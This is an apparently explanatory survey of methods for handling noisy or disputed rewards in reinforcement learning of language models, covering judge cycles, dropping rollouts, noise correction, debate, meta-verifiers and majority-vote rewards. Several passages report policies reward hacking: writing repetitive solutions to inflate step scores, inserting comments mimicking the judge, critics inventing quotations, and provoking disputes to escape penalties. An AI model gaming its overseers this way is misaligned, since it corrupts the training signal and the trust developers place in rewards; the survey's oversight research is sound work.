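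In the earlier example of four rollouts, A and D are correct. Suppose the judge prefers A to D and B, D to B and C, and B to C, but also C to A. The last preference creates a cycle, and removing it leaves the ranking A, D, B, C. The rewards for the rollouts, in that order, change from +1, +1, −1, −1 to +2, +1, −1, −2. The unfiltered rewards already had the right signs, so the filter only changed the size of the updates here.

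Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The trained model scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard with the filter and 51.6 when the reward was the share of comparisons won. The difference is slightly larger than the standard deviation across five runs. Resolving cycles at random also gave 51.6, which suggests that any gain comes from choosing the right preferences to remove.

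A judge can produce few cycles and still be inaccurate. Of four prompts that Liu and colleagues gave the judge, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) also had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), because it led the judge to declare more ties. The method is meant for random errors and does not remove consistent bias, since a judge that always prefers the longer response, for example, never produces a cycle.

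## Dropping, down-weighting or correcting disputed rewards

Some disputes take too many resources to settle, and in others even the strongest judge gives no verdict, as happened with 44% of the cases in the cascade by Jung and colleagues. The training program can then delete the rollout, keep it with an advantage of zero, reduce its influence, or keep the disputed reward and correct the update for the overseers' known error rates.

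### Effects on the rest of the group

A rollout with a reward of zero can still have a nonzero advantage. Suppose a group of eight has four undisputed rollouts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and four disputed ones. If the program gives the disputed rollouts a reward of 0, it penalizes them as much as the undisputed failures. A reward of 0.5 would give them an advantage of zero, but only because the undisputed rewards also average 0.5. If the undisputed rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, a reward of 0.5 would give each disputed rollout an advantage of +0.38.

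To get an advantage of exactly zero, the program can give each disputed rollout the mean reward of the undisputed ones.

| Treatment of the four disputed rollouts | Undisputed passes | Undisputed failures | Disputed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | +1 | −1 | none |
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mean of the undisputed rewards | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Using the mean has the side effect of enlarging the other advantages. Four rewards at the mean shrink the group's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.354, so the other advantages grow in size from 1 to 1.41. In general, if a share $u$ of the group is undisputed, the remaining advantages grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{u}$. With only one undisputed pass and one undisputed failure among eight rollouts, the advantages would be +2 and −2. The undisputed verdicts therefore count most in the groups with the most disputes, which may be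 where the overseers are least reliable. A developer can prevent this by calculating the standard deviation from the undisputed rollouts alone, or by not dividing by it.

Deletion can have a similar effect. If the program averages the update over the remaining four rollouts, each counts for a quarter of the group's update instead of an eighth.

### Dropping rollouts when judges disagree

*Judging the Judges* tested the substitution of the mean with two judges, who rate each rollout from 1 to 5 against a rubric. For ratings $x_1$ and $x_2$, the program drops the rollout if

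$$\frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{4} > \tau$$

With $\tau$ at 0.30, the setting used for medical prompts, it drops rollouts whose ratings differ by more than 1.2 points.

The paper also tested a softer method, which gives less weight to an uncertain judge. It uses the probability that a judge assigns to each possible rating to calculate the expected rating and its variance $V$. The judge's weight is $1/(1+V)$. For example, a judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. If the other judge is certain of a 4, the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the plain average of 3.5.

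The experimenters trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt. The next table gives its scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The untrained model scored 0.257, and the best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339.

| Judges | Combined rating | No dropping | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
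| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Neither pair beat the best single judge until the program dropped disputed rollouts. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, however, soft weights alone beat dropping disputes alone, which scored 0.295 with whole-number ratings, and combining the two methods beat both. Hard filtering is therefore not better than soft weighting in general. The weighting formula also mattered. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating scored 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266, while the variance formula scored 0.336.

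These gains may be smaller than they appear. With Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 5% of rollouts raised the score on the subset from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. A real effect would probably change more smoothly, so chance differences between training runs may shift scores by several points. The intervals given for HealthBench account only for the choice of test questions, not for this variation. When DeepSeek's ratings were used only to identify disputes and GPT-4o mini supplied every reward, dropping raised the score by just 0.003. On a graduate-level science test, with five training runs per method, the combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, not a significant difference.

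A simpler remedy, subtracting each judge's group mean before comparing the ratings, might also have resolved most of the disputes. In four later runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the program dropped 25% of 25,600 rollouts, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped ones. A consistent difference in leniency needn't matter for training, because only differences within a group count. Suppose one judge rates four rollouts 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the other rates them 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The rule drops all four, even though the judges agree completely about which are better. Subtracting the group means first would keep them all.

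Not every dispute in those runs was harmless, though. One rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. GPT-4o mini gave 4.99 to a rollout that argued the opposite, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Dropping that rollout avoids rewarding it but also discards DeepSeek's correct objection.

### What dropping costs

In the running example, the checker and the judge disagree on 1,060 of the 5,000 correct rollouts and 500 of the 5,000 wrong ones. Dropping all disputes loses 21% of the correct rollouts but only 10% of the wrong ones. The loss is uneven because each overseer makes about half or more of its mistakes on correct rollouts. Dropping the disputes also removes more right verdicts by the checker (912) than wrong ones (648).

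Whether that slows learning depends on the prompt. The earlier formula for learning speed is also the correlation between a rollout's reward and the rollout's correctness, so it works for rewards between 0 and 1. The next table applies it to large groups and gives speeds relative to a perfect overseer.

| Rule | 10% of rollouts correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker wins | 90% | 86% | 61% |
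| Either accepts | 68% | 89% | 88% |
| Drop every dispute | 88% | 90% | 87% |
| Accept what the checker accepts, drop the other disputes | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| Reward equals the probability of being correct | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| Stronger judge decides disputes | 97% | 97% | 89% |

Dropping every dispute is never far behind the better of the two precedence rules, whereas each of those rules does badly at one end of the difficulty range. Dropping is therefore attractive when a developer doesn't know how difficult the prompts will be. Part of its speed comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the remaining rollouts larger advantages. Without that division, dropping would reach only 82% on prompts that the policy solves half the time, slightly below "checker wins" at 86%.

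The best reward computable from the two verdicts is the probability that the rollout is correct, because no other function of the verdicts correlates as well with the truth, so in theory soft rewards beat hard filters. In this example, the advantage over dropping every disputed rollout is only one to three points, and it requires accurate error rates and an estimate of how often the policy solves each prompt. A developer can get almost all of that advantage by accepting the 448 rollouts that only the checker accepts, 96% of which are correct, and dropping the 1,112 that only the judge accepts.

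These speeds are based on random errors, but the policy can also exploit dropping. A wrong rollout gets a negative advantage if both overseers reject it and zero if it fools only one of them, so the policy can escape a penalty by causing disputes, though it can't earn a reward that way.

### Who loses the most data

The average loss can hide a much larger loss for one kind of answer. Suppose 1,000 of the correct rollouts give their answers in words. The checker rejects 500 of these but only 200 of the other 4,000. If the judge still accepts 90% of each kind, the two overseers disagree on half of the correct answers in words and 14% of the others. The total number of disagreements is still 1,060, but the policy receives far fewer rewards for answering in words. It may learn to avoid such answers, or never learn to answer the questions that need them.

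Dropping disputed rollouts is also more likely to leave the policy with no correct examples on hard prompts, even if every correct rollout has the same chance of being disputed. The probability is 21% when a group contains one correct rollout and about 0.2% when it contains four.

There is little direct evidence of such harm in training. *Judging the Judges* warns that its filter could remove cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses, but doesn't measure how often this happens. On 132 HealthBench prompts in the "emergent" category, its best policy scored 0.034 below the untrained model, despite improving overall. Dropping may not be the cause, since policies trained with DeepSeek or GPT-4o mini as the only judge also got worse there, by 0.011 and 0.049 respectively. To look for this harm, a developer would have to compare the share of dropped rollouts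 across subjects, languages and answer formats.

### When the answer is right but the reasoning is not

A checker that looks only at the answer can also disagree with a process reward model that scores each step. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such disagreements to choose training data. Its method, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and separates those that passed the check from those that failed. It keeps the passes with the highest average step scores, and either the failures with the lowest scores or a random selection of failures.

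The program keeps the numbers of passes and failures as equal as possible. If 12 of 16 rollouts pass and it needs eight, it keeps all four failures and the four passes with the best step scores. Unlike ordinary dropping, this always leaves a full group for the update, but it requires generating twice as many rollouts. The program uses the step scores only to choose which rollouts to keep, and their rewards come from the checker alone.

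The alternative is to blend the two scores into one reward. Ye and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Checker alone | Blended reward | PROF, random failures kept | PROF, lowest-scoring failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

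Blending did worse than the checker alone each time. With blending, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score. PROF gives it less opportunity to do this, because a high step score can't turn a failure into a pass. The two PROF variants differed on Llama, probably because the process model was trained on Qwen's outputs and scored Llama's failures wrongly.

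PROF is still a weak detector of bad reasoning. Claude, used as a judge, found flaws in 26% of the correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When PROF discarded half of the correct answers, it removed 66% of the flawed ones and, by implication, about 44% of the sound ones, so the flawed share fell only from 26% to 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct answers from the PROF policy and 8% from the policy trained with the checker alone.

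The selection worked better than random filtering, which barely improved on the checker. Ranking passes and failures together worked worst, because failed solutions often contain many good steps and the program therefore discarded a disproportionate share of them. Ye and colleagues warn that a process model that favors certain styles of reasoning could filter out valid but unusual solutions.

### What carries over from research on wrong labels

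Researchers who train classifiers on mislabeled data have long faced the same choice between filtering out bad labels and correcting them. Small-loss selection keeps the examples that the model fits well, because models tend to learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. Co-teaching trains two models side by side and uses each to select small-loss examples for the other, to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

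Small-loss selection can fail badly in reinforcement learning. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 800 mathematics problems, replacing half of the reference answers with wrong answers that the policy had produced. The trained policy averaged 18.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 35.5 without selection and 34.8 with random selection. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the rollouts for a prompt received the same reward, so the method often selects prompts that give the policy nothing to learn from.

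A wrong reference can also be easier to satisfy than a correct one, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment. Co-teaching would have the same problem if the same wrong answers were easy for both models.

Another method from this literature updates two classifiers only on the examples where their predictions differ. This does not conflict with dropping disputed rewards, because the classifiers' disagreement shows that at least one of them still has something to learn, while a dispute between overseers puts the label itself in doubt.

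In reinforcement learning, disagreement among the learner's own answers is a useful signal for choosing training examples. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model classify each of 677 examples six times. Training only on the 61 examples with mixed answers gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Training on examples the model always got right gave 0.79. Those examples provide little signal because their rollouts mostly get the same reward. The paper's claim that removing the hardest examples also helped is less convincing, since removing them lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.86.

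Confident learning finds labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions on examples it wasn't trained on, estimates how often each class is mislabeled as another, and removes the likely errors. The method is easiest to apply to checking a dataset's reference answers before training. Open-ended answers have no fixed list of classes, but each reference can be classed as right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues found a way to relabel examples during training. Their program tracks the policy's most common answer to each prompt. That answer replaces the reference if it has also been the most common historically and its share of the rollouts is rising fast enough. Suppose the reference is 12, but the policy's most common answer is 15, and its share of the rollouts rises from 30% to 35%, 45%, 50% and 60% over five passes through the data. The fitted slope is 7.5 percentage points per pass,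 above the recommended threshold of 5, so 15 becomes the new reference.

Yang and colleagues also ran experiments in which the wrong references were strings that the policy would almost never produce. No rollout matches such a reference, so the prompt has no effect on training, as if the developer had identified it perfectly and discarded it. This makes it possible to compare keeping, discarding and relabeling:

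| Wrong references | Kept | In effect discarded | Relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 36.1 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 21.7 | 36.2 | 25.1 |

When 30% to 70% of the references were wrong, discarding the wrong ones scored less than two points higher than keeping them, because this also removed many of the policy's prompts. Relabeling did much better at 50%, but its scores don't fall steadily as more references are wrong, so small differences in the table mean little. At 90%, relabeling recovered only part of the loss. Relabeling relies on the policy producing the right answer more often than the wrong reference answer, and it can entrench a mistake if the policy is consistently wrong.

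### Correcting for the average error

Classification researchers also use two methods that keep wrong labels and correct for them. Backward correction changes the loss so that its average over the labeling errors equals the loss on clean labels. Forward correction converts the model's predictions into predictions of the noisy labels. Yang and colleagues consider methods of this kind unsuitable for reinforcement learning because there are too many possible answers to list. But a pass-or-fail verdict has only two values, so a developer needs only the false-positive and false-negative rates to make the correction.

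Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted both corrections. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give the backward version as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the overseer's verdict, 1 or 0. The denominator is J. For the checker in the running example, a pass becomes 1.164 and a failure becomes −0.005. A correct rollout then has an average reward of 1 and a wrong one has an average of 0, as with a perfect overseer.

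The correction works only on average. In the earlier group of four where the checker wrongly rejects D, the corrected rewards are 1.164, −0.005, −0.005 and −0.005, so D still has the same reward as the two wrong rollouts. If the program subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, D's advantage changes from −0.25 to −0.29, so the correction makes this mistake slightly worse. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the division cancels the correction, as it does HERO's prompt weights.

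El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor in GRPO with an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. This enlarges each prompt's update by as much as random errors had shrunk it. With the running example's checker, updates grow by 11% on prompts the policy solves 10% of the time and by 63% on prompts it solves 90% of the time.

To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data, altered half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and had the reward model grade them all. The next table gives accuracy on school arithmetic problems after training on the remaining data without dividing by the standard deviation.

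| Policy | Reward model | FPR / FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based | 21.6% / 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 2.0% / 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based | 21.6% / 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 2.0% / 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

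These gains may come from larger updates rather than from removing errors. Without division by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies the reward part of every update by a constant, 1/J. A developer could get the same effect by weakening the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. In a test with random errors, the corrected Llama policy reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for a policy trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but training on clean rewards with equally large updates might have improved the result too.

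The results for full GRPO are even harder to interpret. El Mansouri and colleagues included a version that corrects the rewards and then divides by the corrected rewards' standard deviation. By their argument, this version should perform the same as no correction, yet its accuracy with the Llama-based reward model was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for the uncorrected run. Chance differences between runs therefore appear to be larger than the 2.7- and 2.8-point gains from the full correction.

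The forward correction of Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, $e$. It weights each accepted rollout by $e$ and each rejected one by $e-1$. With the running example's checker, these weights are 0.14 and −0.86. Correct rollouts have an average weight of 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0, and wrong ones average −0.856. On average, the update therefore pushes only against wrong rollouts, whatever the false-positive rate. The two weights differ by 1, just as the original rewards do, so subtracting the group mean afterwards would undo the change.

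Cai and colleagues report that both corrections outperformed uncorrected training in mathematics, and that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable at higher error rates. They estimate $e$ during training by having a small language model recheck some of the checker's rejections. A successful appeal here can update an average that affects every rollout, as well as changing the reward of the rollout concerned as in the appeals described earlier.

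The estimate depends on the accuracy of the model that rechecks the rejections. In the running example, the judge would accept about 98 of 500 sampled rejections. Scaling this up gives an estimate of 1,112 false negatives and a rate of 20%, when the true figures are 700 and 14%. To correct for this, the developer needs to audit a small sample of the judge's verdicts.

Neither correction can fix errors that depend on the prompt. With random errors and a positive J, uncorrected rewards already push in the right direction on average, as Rad and colleagues showed, and a correction mainly changes the size or steadiness of the updates. A wrong reference reverses the direction for its prompt, and a correction based on the average error rate can't undo that. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the forward correction didn't make up for wrong references, even with the true error rate. With human errors in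 database queries, policies trained with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on corrected data, and on one model the correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

### When to discard

Discarding a disputed reward makes the most sense when either verdict could easily be right and no affordable judge would do much better. In the running example, this is true of the rollouts that only the judge accepts, 57% of which are correct, but not of those that only the checker accepts. If the audit shows that one side is usually right in a certain kind of dispute, the developer should follow that side. If one judge is just more lenient than the other, it is better to adjust the ratings.

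A dispute caused by a faulty task or reference calls for removing the whole prompt, because every rollout for it may have the wrong reward. Repair is better if the developer has the resources, especially when the same label will be used many times. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for a model that transcribes documents. Transcriptions that fail the pipeline's checks go to a larger model for correction, and then to people if that doesn't work. This can keep difficult pages in the training data, such as those with complicated tables, which the model most needs to learn from.

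Removing bad references is more urgent for some policies than for others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that replacing up to 30% of references with the model's most frequent wrong answer had little effect in most settings, although Llama models learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. Zhu and Kang saw accuracy fall at every error rate they tested. A developer can't assume that a small share of bad references is harmless, but with a small dataset, removing many prompts to eliminate a few bad references could easily do more damage than leaving those references in.

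## What to do when no judge is clearly better than the policy

Escalation helps only if the next judge is less likely to be wrong than the current verdict, which may not be true at the top of the chain. Suppose the last judge in the running example accepts 60% of correct rollouts and 50% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.1. If this judge decides the 1,560 disagreements, the rule's J is 0.851. Using the checker's verdict instead gives 0.856 and needs no extra calls.

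A weak last judge can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also report that the verifier that caught only 17% of strong models' wrong answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If the 17% and the 49% applied to the same prompts, the verifier would accept 51% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones, so J would be 0.51 − 0.83 = −0.32 and training would favor wrong answers.

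Adding more judges helps little if they share errors, and even a strong judge can fail under training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies learned adversarial outputs that a strong judge rated highly. Research on scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor can't fully evaluate, looks for ways to make a weak judge more accurate. The alternative is to find evidence that doesn't depend on a judge.

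### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Each debater is rewarded for winning, which gives it a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to decide the points in dispute, not solve the whole problem. In theory, this lets a judge settle much harder questions than it could solve alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the original proof that, if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time.

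Real models don't play optimally, so debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports this assumption. But a debater can make an argument so intricate that the judge can't find the flaw, even with an honest opponent's help.

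Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate during training. Their policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. It wrote a solution and then a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solution, the solution's reward was 0.75 and the critique's was 0.25.

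Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge. After 30% of the run, about 90% of its solutions contained tricks such as comments written to look like the judge's, and accuracy fell while the reward rose. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop a run.

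Getting this result required careful balancing. In early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such limits, the critic will hack the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the ordinary judge. Models also learned more slowly under debate, with a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch used for solutions.

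Debate is less dependable when the models haven't been trained for it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known technology. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop may be due to chance.

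### One critique, or many small checks

A developer who only wants a better label may not need a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges that read a model's answer and its defense of that answer with judges that also read arguments from a critic, which was free to agree with the answer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must find the rule behind a pattern of colored grids. The table gives the change in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers) and how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

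| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

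Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic instead of checking the answer. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. But before adding a critic, a developer can use an audited sample to measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections.

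Most of the improvement came from the judges' false-positive rates, which fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairs, while false negatives barely changed. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing. The improvement may not hold in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The critic probably has to keep learning as the solver changes.

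Decomposition splits the judge's work into smaller questions about single steps or requirements, as a rubric does. This works if a wrong answer contains at least one part that the judge can recognize as wrong, and if the judge rarely rejects sound parts. Even a low rate of false rejections adds up over a long solution. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it rejects 33% of correct 20-step solutions.

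The evidence for decomposition is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a benchmark but trained better policies. When Kenton and colleagues made the solver divide its work into short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format interfered with the mathematics.

### Checking the verifier's reasoning

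A judge can give the right score for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a verifier to describe a proof's flaws and predict its score. The verifier's reward was one minus the difference between its score and the experts' score, so it could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while describing flaws that didn't exist.

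To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied those quality grades, so they may overstate the improvement.

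The method assumes that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If so, repeated attempts can make up for a weak verifier. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time, and the meta-verifier only has to confirm it. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs. The program generates several analyses of each proof, and a reported flaw counts only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirm it.

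| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| Enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score | That score |
| No analysis reports a flaw that the checks confirm | 1 |
| Anything else | Discard the proof or ask an expert |

This rule completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. Its weak point is the second row, where a flawed proof gets full marks if every analysis misses the flaw. Running the same model more times won't help if it consistently misses that kind of flaw.

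The policy also had to grade its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof got 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately explained why the proof failed, and nothing if the self-assessment called it complete. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment got 1.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. These results took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model could usually identify what was wrong. Proofs are a favorable case, though, because experts largely agree on what counts as a flaw in a proof and agree much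 less about flaws in research plans or advice.

### Training on the weaker label anyway

A developer can also accept that the judge is weaker and use its labels as they are. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model did better than its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization.

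One explanation is that the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge and the weak labels only show it which knowledge to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explicitly assumes this in its theory. Other researchers credit the stronger model's greater capacity, heavier regularization, or stopping training before the model has absorbed the errors in the weak labels. If early stopping is the reason, a long reinforcement learning run could undo the benefit.

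Newer methods often transfer what the weak model learned instead of its verdicts, according to the overview in *Allspark* (2026). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a small model before and after its own reinforcement learning. The stronger model writes the rollouts, and each token $y_t$ gets the reward

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t)}$$

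where each $\pi$ is the probability that version of the small model gives the token in context. If training raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69. Weaknesses that affect both versions equally cancel out. The method can fail when the small model's improvement isn't meaningful on the text that the stronger model writes, which is probably more common when the gap between them is large.

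Neither approach removes consistent errors. A policy could learn the wrong answers that a weak judge regularly accepts, just as Zhu and Kang's policies learned from wrong references.

### The policy's own majority vote

Some training methods use no separate overseer. The program takes the most common answer among a prompt's rollouts as the label and rewards the rollouts that match it:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

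Rewarding rollouts that match the majority answer can work surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight rollouts give 15, 15, 12, 9, 7, 4, 20 and 3. The majority answer is wrong, but the five other wrong answers correctly get no reward. After more training, seven rollouts might give 15 and one 12, and then all eight rewards are wrong. Once all eight give 15, the advantages are zero and the policy is stuck on the wrong answer.

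Using majority voting as the reward has produced large gains on small sets of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, though this result is hard to interpret because the model may have seen some benchmark problems before. In longer runs on full training sets, this reward and others based on the model's own confidence eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Average scores can also hide damage. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned, although average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

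### Letting a proof decide

*JURY-RL* uses the majority vote to choose which answer to check, but doesn't reward an answer just for winning the vote. A program translates the problem and the chosen answer into the formal language Lean and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Checking only one answer per prompt reduces the computation needed.

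If the program finds no proof, the majority answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. The fallback, ResZero, then bases the rewards mainly on the minority answers. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the rollouts. For a minority rollout, let $z_i$ be the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these shares. With a small constant $c$, the rewards are

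$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for a minority answer} \\ -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \end{cases}$$

Suppose four rollouts give the answer 15, three give 12 and one gives 9, and $c$ is 0.01, as in the experiments. The rewards are −0.003 for 15, +0.086 for 12 and −0.248 for 9, and the GRPO advantages are −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. Here the fallback mostly promotes the second most popular answer, which may also be wrong. It hardly penalizes the unproved majority, although the paper describes it as doing so. If the minority answers were all different, the majority would get a substantial penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

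The experimenters trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, which also cover programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
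| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

With ResZero, the method matched training on true answers. Falling back on the majority vote when no proof existed was worse than using the vote throughout, probably because the majority answer is more likely to be wrong in those cases. Giving no reward in those cases was much safer.

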